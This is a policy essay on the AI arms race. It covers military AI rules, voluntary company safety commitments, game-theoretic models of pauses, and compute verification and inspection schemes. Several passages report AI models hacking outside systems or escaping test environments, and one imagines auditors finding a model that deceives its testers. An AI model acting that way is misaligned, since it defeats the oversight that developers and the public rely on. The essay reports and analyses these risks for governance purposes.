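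Finally, someone may object and be ignored. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A protocol that lets staff raise concerns but gives nobody the power to act on them can only record those concerns.

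### Rules on conduct and limits on speed

A rule may require a human to approve each strike, or a company to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Neither requirement directly limits how soon the next model can arrive. Such a rule slows development only if complying takes time that the developer cannot make up elsewhere.

A protocol can therefore make a race safer while making a pause harder to agree on. Suppose a protocol lowers the risk of catastrophe in the running example by a quarter whenever anyone advances, from 0.4 to 0.3 with two racers and from 0.2 to 0.15 with one. Mutual racing is then worth 1.3 instead of 1.0. A mutual pause is still worth 2.5, but advancing against a rival that pauses is now worth 3.45, so the gain from breaking a pause grows from 0.7 to 0.95.

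The same numbers help explain which protocols people follow. Suppose that, when both countries race, each country that complies lowers the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. With 3 at stake, that reduction is worth 0.15 to each country. If the burden of complying is 0.1, each country will comply whatever the other does. If the burden is 0.2, both would be better off by 0.1 if they complied together, but neither will comply unless the other is bound to do the same. Protocols therefore need enforcement, through a penalty or a verified agreement, only when the burden of complying exceeds a country's own benefit from it.

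### The Pentagon's rules

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them.

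The directive is stricter than a statement of principles because it names the people who can refuse approval. But it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack. It requires an "appropriate" level of human judgment, which depends on the weapon and the situation. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, though not the legal review. Many weapons whose targets an operator has selected are also exempt from the senior review, and accepting a computer's suggestion after two seconds arguably counts as selecting a target.

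Ethics protocols therefore depend heavily on definitions. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, a problem that matters more as the Pentagon puts AI into more of its weapons. He favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

The directive binds everyone in the department except the people who can rewrite it, and since 2025 those people have mostly wanted to move faster. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational weapons testing by about half, to 46 people. In his January 2026 memo, he ranked slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment and told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI. In June, Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate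 use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

A supplier can try to enforce its own protocol. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, and the dispute went to court. OpenAI quickly agreed to supply models for classified work, under terms that it said kept similar limits. The episode shows that a company can refuse its government, but also that refusing hurts the company more than it hurts a customer with other suppliers.

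Congress could make some of these rules harder to change by passing them into law, which a secretary of defense could not cancel by memo. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but a panel's approval is only an early step toward a law.

### Declarations by states

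Several groups of states have also issued joint declarations on military AI. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to review weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test systems throughout their working lives and keep the ability to switch them off. The same year, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

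| Declaration | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 at the summit | No | No |

None of these documents is legally binding or provides for inspections. A state that breaks one risks only its reputation, and outsiders will rarely know enough to accuse it. An army can truthfully report that it trains its operators and tests its weapons without revealing whether the training is any good.

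Support has also fallen. China and the United States both endorsed the call to action in The Hague in 2023, but by 2026 neither would sign. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments' position as a prisoner's dilemma, since each wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while its adversaries do not. His description is a little surprising, because a state can endorse these promises and still build almost any weapon it wants. The refusals may therefore reflect a general reluctance to accept foreign advice on military AI more than the limits these promises would impose. The two countries' Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions suggests that they have not rejected the subject entirely.

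The Political Declaration also lost its most specific promise before most states endorsed it. The February 2023 version included a promise of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final November text did not. Dropping a demanding clause can attract more signatories, but it also reduces what they commit to.

### UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty would bind the states that joined it. Governments have discussed one on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. These include the principles that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

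The group decides by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. In 2023 the members gave it the more specific task of drafting the elements of an agreement, but did not decide whether that agreement would be binding. Its mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026, which also required consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

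States that want a treaty have turned to the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority to pass. In November 2025, 156 states backed one in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Five voted against it, including Russia and the United States, though the United States had voted for a resolution on the subject in 2023. The vote shows that most governments want rules, but a General Assembly resolution does not bind the few that build the most advanced weapons.

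China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. One of its criteria is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would prohibit little that anyone plans to build.

Even a strict treaty that kept a human in charge of each strike would let the United States and China train stronger general-purpose models as fast as they liked. For people who mainly fear losing control of those models, the treaty might be most useful as practice in negotiating with a rival about software.

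### What companies promised and what they did

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including to test models before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and tell the public about risks. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. Some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time.

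In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into a detailed list of actions and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over 50 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

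These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security could get no credit for it, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. Still, the public cannot give credit for work that nobody outside the company can see. The low score for security also fits the pattern in the running example, since protecting weights against a foreign intelligence service is expensive and much of the benefit goes to others.

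The second large set of promises came from the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including China's Zhipu, and the number later grew to 20. Each promised to publish a framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds, which was a real but conditional limit on speed.

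Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published, none of them from Chinese companies, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 percent, so companies could make much of the improvement by adopting practices already in use.

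Companies' plans were weakest on setting limits, the area that matters most in a race. They generally did not specify the capability level at which they would pause development, or put a number on how much risk they would accept. Without such a number, a company can always decide that its next model is still within bounds. The study graded written plans, and a company might behave better or worse than its plan. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its own commitment to pause, which suggests that even a clear threshold may not last once competitors get close to it.

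Companies can also dispute what a promise covers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

### From commitments to the White House Accord

The Biden administration called the companies' voluntary commitments an "important bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) said they were valuable but had to lead to binding rules. An executive order in October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it on his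 first day back in office, in January 2025.

Trump's administration later returned to voluntary measures. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary framework for companies to share advanced models with the government. CGTN (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the order but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a White House meeting in August produced another voluntary framework, and that the government annoyed smaller laboratories by keeping the rules private.

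The most prominent of these deals is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which Trump signed with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models got into outside systems or beyond their test environments. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner for Xi and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

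The text is under 400 words long and contains no dates. In December the companies agreed on a first set of deadlines with a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The deadlines appear in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Layer | What each company is to do | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Plan by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
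| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by December 31 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by January 31 |

On paper, this reporting chain is better than those of 2023 because it separates the people who run the controls from the people who check them, and lets both report to the board. But the chain ends inside the company. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports to a committee of directors, who answer to shareholders with a great deal to gain from the next model. The companies have also set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

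The accord also sets no penalties. According to TechSpot, companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A moral obligation can matter to people who feel it, but it is odd to rely on one when the companies' leaders say that competition leaves them little choice.

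### Why the accord does not slow the race

In his model of three competing laboratories, Gan finds that the accord does not change the incentive to speed up, because it sets no limit on speed. The accord can reduce risk only by making development safer at whatever pace the laboratories choose.

Gan estimates how much this could achieve by forcing every laboratory to spend more on safety:

| Share of computing power for safety | Share that racing laboratories put into stronger models | Probability of catastrophe |
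|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% |

In the model, a catastrophe is more likely than not even when 25 percent of computing power goes to safety. One reason is that safety research has diminishing returns. Half of all safety learning happens without dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so five times as much computing power for safety produces only about 1.6 times as much learning per month. The other reason is that the laboratories respond to the lower danger by racing harder.

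Gan argues that making the accord's four layers law would not lower the risk to the 4.1 percent expected under a common limit on speed, because each laboratory could still choose its own pace even if audits were compulsory.

The exact figures deserve little weight. The model leaves out revenue from customers, so its laboratories can abandon customers to race. Real companies might keep more of their computing power for paying users and race less. Extra safety spending would then help more than the table shows.

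Gan also does not model the audits. An auditor might discover that an AI system deceives its testers, and a frightened board might stop the training run. That would slow at least one company, and possibly others if the finding became public. But the accord does not require publication, so rivals may never learn that they have the same problem.

The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings could in principle produce the common limit on speed that Gan recommends, but an agreement among competitors to hold back new products could raise antitrust concerns. The government would probably have to approve such an agreement, and its leaders want American companies to go faster.

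### When voluntary commitments work

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues are more optimistic about voluntary commitments, if breaking one has consequences. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022) builds on their earlier model of a race in which developers can take precautions or skip them. Skipping them lets a developer move faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever approach is doing better.

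Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is large enough for the other costs not to matter. The result depends on the risk of disaster:

- Below 33 percent, two developers that skip precautions do better on average than two careful ones, because the extra speed is worth the risk.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, both would do better if both were careful, but skipping precautions spreads anyway.
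- Above 78 percent, developers become careful without any outside pressure.

For a speed advantage *s*, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Both rise as *s* increases, so the danger must be greater before developers take precautions on their own.

A 50 percent risk falls in the middle range. If the prize is worth 1 to a careful developer that wins alone, two careful developers expect 0.5 each. If only one skips precautions, it expects 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75, and its rival gets nothing. If both skip them, each expects 0.375. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise doesn't change them unless breaking it carries a penalty. A penalty above 0.375 would make the promise worth keeping whatever the rival does.

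A regulator could instead punish everyone who skips precautions, whether or not they had promised anything. Han and colleagues object that this would stop developers from taking risks even when the risk is low enough that taking it benefits society. They propose letting developers choose whether to commit, and punishing only those that commit and then cheat. An institution or the other developers that committed can carry out the punishment. In their model, this leads to good outcomes in every version of a short race they consider.

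Developers also need a reason to join. On the figures above, a developer gets 0.5 from joining and 0.75 from staying out if the members remain careful. Joining is better only if the members would respond to an outsider by dropping their precautions, which would leave the outsider with 0.375. A club like this therefore depends on a threat to race against anyone who refuses to join, and carrying out that threat would be dangerous if the technology could harm everyone.

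The model is hard to apply to advanced AI mainly because Han and colleagues assume that a disaster mostly hurts the developer that took the risk. If a disaster would also destroy rivals and everyone else, risk-taking is much less likely to benefit society, and there is less reason to let developers stay out of an agreement. Even for ordinary risks, the White House Accord meets only half of their conditions, because companies joined voluntarily but nobody has promised to punish one that cheats.

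### The case for protocols

A protocol can still prevent accidents, particularly when the organisation following it would be among the victims. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking them for enemy missiles, killing three airmen. The batteries' human operators had learned to trust the system. Better training and more realistic tests would have served the armed forces' own interests, whatever their adversaries did. An army that wants reliable weapons has similar reasons to follow a good protocol on AI.

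Protocols can also spread an idea until rivals accept it. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Xi joined Biden in affirming a similar principle. It is hard to show that the earlier promise led to this, since China may never have wanted a machine to make that decision. But the two governments could draw on wording that already existed. It is also easier to complain about a rival's conduct when the rival has publicly accepted the standard.

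Promises to follow ethics protocols may be most useful as preparation for law. Companies that have written safety frameworks and hired auditors learn which procedures are practical, and legislators can then make them compulsory. California did this with a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which was previously voluntary.

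Voluntary promises can also delay law by making it seem unnecessary. Basu reports that after the White House Accord was signed, Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". The 2023 commitments came with a stronger promise of legislation, but Congress did not deliver it.

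Binding rules also need penalties large enough to matter to companies. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is little compared with the $30 billion or more that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September 2026.

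## What verification adds, and what it costs

The main penalty for cheating on an AI pause is that the rival starts racing again. Verification can make that threat credible by revealing cheating before the cheater gains a decisive lead.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan adds monitoring to the running example. The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, which the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race and each gets 1.0. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If one country cheats, proof turns up at random, an average of *m* times a month. If proof arrives within the response window of *w* months, the honest country can start racing again, and each gets 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2.

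If *D* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating on an honest rival is worth 3.2 − 2.2*D*. This equals 2.5, the value of complying, when *D* is about 32 percent. With *m* findings a month and a window of *w* months, the chance of discovery is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), so a 12-month window requires about 0.032 findings a month for both countries. At that rate, the average wait for proof is 31 months. Monitoring can deter a breakout even if it would usually miss one, because a country caught cheating loses so much.

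A country that tries a breakout anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. This level of monitoring is therefore poor protection against a government that overestimates its chance of going undetected, or that values control more than Gan assumes. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

Both countries also have to be willing to accept the cost of monitoring. Gan sets that cost at 27 times the monthly rate of findings for each country. The minimum monitoring needed for deterrence then costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, which is still better than racing. Neither country would accept a cost above 1.5, its whole gain from mutual restraint. That limits monitoring to 0.056 findings a month, enough to catch about half of all breakouts within 12 months. Catching 90 percent would be acceptable only if the multiplier fell by about 71 percent. Gan chose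 27 for illustration, and nobody knows the real figure.

Even with monitoring, each country needs some confidence in the other. If monitoring produces 0.04 findings a month, a country should comply only if it thinks its rival is more than about 64 percent likely to do the same. If each expects the other to cheat, both still race. But enough confidence now makes compliance worthwhile, whereas no amount did in the unverified version of this game.

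### Why the time to respond shrinks

During a pause, both countries stop improving their models, so the gap between them stays the same, but their computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. If the follower breaks out a year into the pause, its research therefore runs twice as fast as it would have at the start, and it catches up sooner with the leader, which is still paused.

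| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A shorter window requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. This happens at month 18.9 of the pause, when the window falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before Gan's pause is due to end at month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin.

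An inspection standard that works at first can also become too slow. Finding a breakout within ten months is good enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up. Slow decisions have a similar effect, and if the leader takes two months to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

The agreement is more fragile between closer rivals. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research, instead of learning mostly from the leader, would catch up too soon for an agreement at the standard price. If the two countries were equal in both capability and computing power, they could cooperate only if a country that cheated needed a long lead to win. If it needed a 12-month lead, cooperation would last until month 12.4, but if it needed only six months, cooperation could not start.

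Both countries can extend the agreement by committing to equal safety research and verifying it. In Gan's illustration, this makes the pause about a third less dangerous, which raises the value of cooperating and extends the agreement to month 25.5. They could also stop adding computing power. The window would then stop shrinking, but customers and safety researchers would be limited to the chips already installed.

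The dates depend on Gan's strong assumption that a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the leader's paused models. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months and then restarted would still finish the takeoff first, at month 39.6. The window therefore matters most if a country can use a temporary lead to do lasting harm, for example in a war.

### What inspectors would look for

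Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace, so inspecting an AI chip doesn't show whether it was used last month to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse make this comparison in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025). They add that nuclear inspectors can set their schedule by estimating how long a state would need to make a bomb, while nobody can predict AI progress that well.

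Most proposals therefore begin with the chips, which are easier to count. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could compare the output of a few factories with sales records, then visit the data centres that bought the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also lists chips that automatically report their location or any unauthorised use, and visits to AI developers, where inspectors would interview staff and read training records.

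Inspectors need evidence of how data centres use their chips, as well as a count of them. They have to distinguish training a model from running an existing one, which is called inference. They also need to know what researchers are working on, since a better algorithm can make the same chips far more productive.

### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for stopping development comes from MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) includes a full draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The treaty's restrictions on development could last for decades, until researchers had a long record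 of solving problems in controlling AI.

The draft sets limits by the total number of calculations that go into training a model:

- Above 10^24, training is illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that amount.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission.

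Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At roughly 10^15 calculations a second per chip, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI models, which *Article VII* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website presents as a reason to join, much as countries without nuclear weapons may keep nuclear materials if they accept international inspections.

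The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines verification. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and intelligence agencies would look for secret projects. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, which makes it easier to monitor. They acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but think the risk of authoritarian rule is greater if a handful of people control the first superintelligence.

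They judged that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and Scher and colleagues repeated this in the July 2026 conference version. They also said that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to it.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in the summer of 2026, describes a less restrictive agreement. The scenario is called Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, then keep developing AI under a ceiling that rises at the same rate for both. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and spend the next five years using it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

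The two governments don't have to trust each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how they take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to sites the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, which is 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if the checks cost half as much. Plan A could still work, since its inspections would reveal much more than Gan's modest monitoring. But the checks would have to become much cheaper or stronger, or the countries would have to limit the growth of computing power during the pause.

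### Which methods are ready

Some of these checks use ordinary methods of inspection, while others depend on equipment that engineers have only begun to build.

| What the parties want to know | Method | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist and who has them | Factory visits, sales records, satellite images and electricity data | Usable now, but needs consent and cooperation |
| Where each new chip is | Location reporting by the chip itself | Proposed for wider use; a chip would have to resist tampering |
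| What a laboratory is doing | Inspectors on site with access to staff and internal records | Usable now, but exposes secrets |
| What a data centre is computing | Recording network traffic and repeating a sample of the work | Early pilots |
| Whether a chip obeys agreed limits | A secure processor that blocks forbidden work | Design proposal |
| Whether a developer has deleted every copy of a model | None | Unsolved |

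The quickest option relies mostly on people. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose that the US and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees, examine equipment and read messages, code and records of computer use. Most AI companies already keep detailed logs of their experiments, so Choussat and Khoja think no new technology is needed. Inspectors could also use AI to search the logs for suspicious work.

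A second approach would reveal less. Devices called network taps would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips. The developer would commit to a fixed record of this traffic before learning which parts inspectors would examine. An isolated computer would then repeat a random sample of the work, and a mismatch would suggest that the chips had been doing something else. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the traffic where a whole cluster connects to the outside world, which avoids putting a device on every chip.

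Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of computations. Suppose they repeat one in every thousand. A developer that ran 5,000 forbidden computations would have less than a 1 percent chance of escaping every check, and a large training run needs far more than 5,000. But this works only if the recorded traffic is complete and the inspectors can reliably repeat the original work.

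The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot version on a single rack of Nvidia chips, as it explains in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its verification equipment and publish the results, including failures. Amodo's own review found that most of the necessary engineering work had not started or was behind schedule, according to *Fides*, an open-source project that tests some of the same ideas in software. The AI Futures Project's estimate that the technology could be ready in one or two years therefore looks optimistic unless funding and staff increase quickly. On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on such tools.

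Ammann has also helped to design a more ambitious system in which a secure processor beside each AI chip checks what it is doing and blocks forbidden work. The processor would keep the details confidential and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Such a system could prevent violations as well as reveal them, but it would mostly apply to future chips.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that monitoring mechanisms must advance beyond prototypes before they can withstand attack by a state. If governments did not trust the equipment, they could still switch off the chips and let their rivals confirm that they were off. Switching them off would also stop people from using existing AI and make the agreement far more expensive.

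Inspectors would also need officials to report to. According to Asia Society, neither government has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier AI. This gap is easier to fix than an engineering problem, but it could delay an agreement just as much.

### Inspections and secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who learn enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to copy a weapon or where to attack it. In 1999, American officials admitted that intelligence agents had worked under cover in UN inspection teams in Iraq.

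The conflict between transparency and security is acute in AI. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, but reading training code may teach them how to train a better model. A list of data centres would help a rival verify a pause, but it would also help them choose targets for sabotage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) names this conflict as one of the main challenges for AI agreements.

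Gan leaves the danger of exposing secrets out of the game, and counts only the money and effort spent on monitoring. Under the minimum deterrent, each country is 0.64 better off than it would be in a race. If inspections also exposed secrets worth more than that to either country, it would refuse to join. The margin falls to 0.30 by month 12 of the pause, and by month 18 it leaves almost no room for loss of secrecy.

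Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies already leak secrets. Employees change jobs and publish research, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or hack networks. Inspectors might therefore reveal little beyond what a determined rival could already steal. This is fair for individual discoveries, but permanent access to a company's code and messages would give a rival much more than occasional theft does. The United States would also lose more than China, because American companies are ahead. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American technological lead.

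Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness could also have benefits, since people could learn which research is frightening and stop doing it. A government that saw superintelligence as a threat to its own survival might accept losing commercial secrets.

Network taps and secure processors could let inspectors confirm a narrow claim, such as that certain chips never trained a model, without seeing the model or its users' data. Zero-knowledge proofs would go further by proving a statement mathematically without revealing anything else, but they still take too much computation for most AI work. Governments can therefore have thorough inspections fairly soon, or wait, possibly years, for more private ones. A limited agreement could start with chip counts and visits to ordinary data centres, which reveal less than access to research laboratories.

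### Better algorithms on the same chips

Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, better algorithms could make AI more dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^24 calculations today. That requirement would fall to 10^22, low enough to need no approval under the draft treaty, in a little over four years at the slow rate and in less than 14 months at the fast rate.

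Average rates also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself cut the necessary computing power by a factor of 7.2. Another breakthrough like that could make the limits too high before inspectors knew to lower them.

Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improved, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and perhaps eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues want to ban some research mainly to avoid this. Even an imperfect ban would help, because slower progress would give inspectors longer to adjust. But a research ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Researchers can discuss ideas without a data centre, and a government may refuse to let foreign inspectors into a classified laboratory to check for AI research.

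Plan A instead assumes that chips and algorithms will keep improving, and aims to finish its work before inspectors lose control. That is reasonable if progress is slow, but it would fail if an early breakthrough let small, unmonitored groups train dangerous models.

### Hidden sites

If inspectors found 98.5 percent of existing chips, a country could still use the other 1.5 percent in a secret project. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach rapid recursive self-improvement and gain a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason to complete Plan A within a decade or two.

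Even a small share of the world's chips can provide a lot of computing power. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate that a secret project would have computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s. That is more than 90,000 times what the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

Spreading training across ordinary computers would probably be harder than hiding a data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered computers reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. Training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret. Companies are still improving distributed training, so inspectors could not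 rely on this obstacle for long.

A secret project can also copy ideas. In Gan's model, the follower's own research achieves only what the leader could with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power, yet the follower catches a halted leader in a year by learning from it. This does not contradict the estimate of a decade, because matching a halted leader is much easier than gaining a decisive advantage over everyone. But it suggests that the estimate depends on how well the open projects keep their methods from the hidden one, which may be harder under Plan A because it makes research more transparent.

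Plan A reduces this danger by relying more on additional chips than on better algorithms, since secret projects can copy algorithms but not chips. But according to the suggestions for further work in *Plan A*, Tom Davidson calls the extra computing power "dry tinder", because companies could quickly use it to develop stronger AI if the agreement collapsed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also warns that an ineffective pause could lead to a faster and more dangerous takeoff later. The same growth in computing power shortens the response window in Gan's game.

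### What happens after a violation

The simplest response to a breakout is for the honest country to resume development. This doesn't require attacking the country that cheated, and the threat is believable in the running example because racing is worth 1.0 to the honest country, while continuing to wait is worth 0.6.

This threat is less believable when a race is more dangerous. At the 80 percent risk of catastrophe in Gan's takeoff simulation, the leader would rather wait than race, and the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Monitoring becomes too expensive at month 10.4, so an agreement could hold for only about four months in the middle of the pause. If a full-speed takeoff is much less dangerous, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries have less to gain from cooperation. With a 25 percent risk at the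 leader's own frontier, they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

Governments would also have to decide whether a finding was real. Gan assumes that every finding is true and public. If inspectors wrongly accused one of the countries in 1 percent of months, a three-year pause would carry about a 30 percent chance of at least one false accusation, and each one could restart the race. A good agreement would therefore let inspectors return quickly to a disputed site and give the accused country a chance to explain before its rival responded, although the time this took would use up part of the response window.

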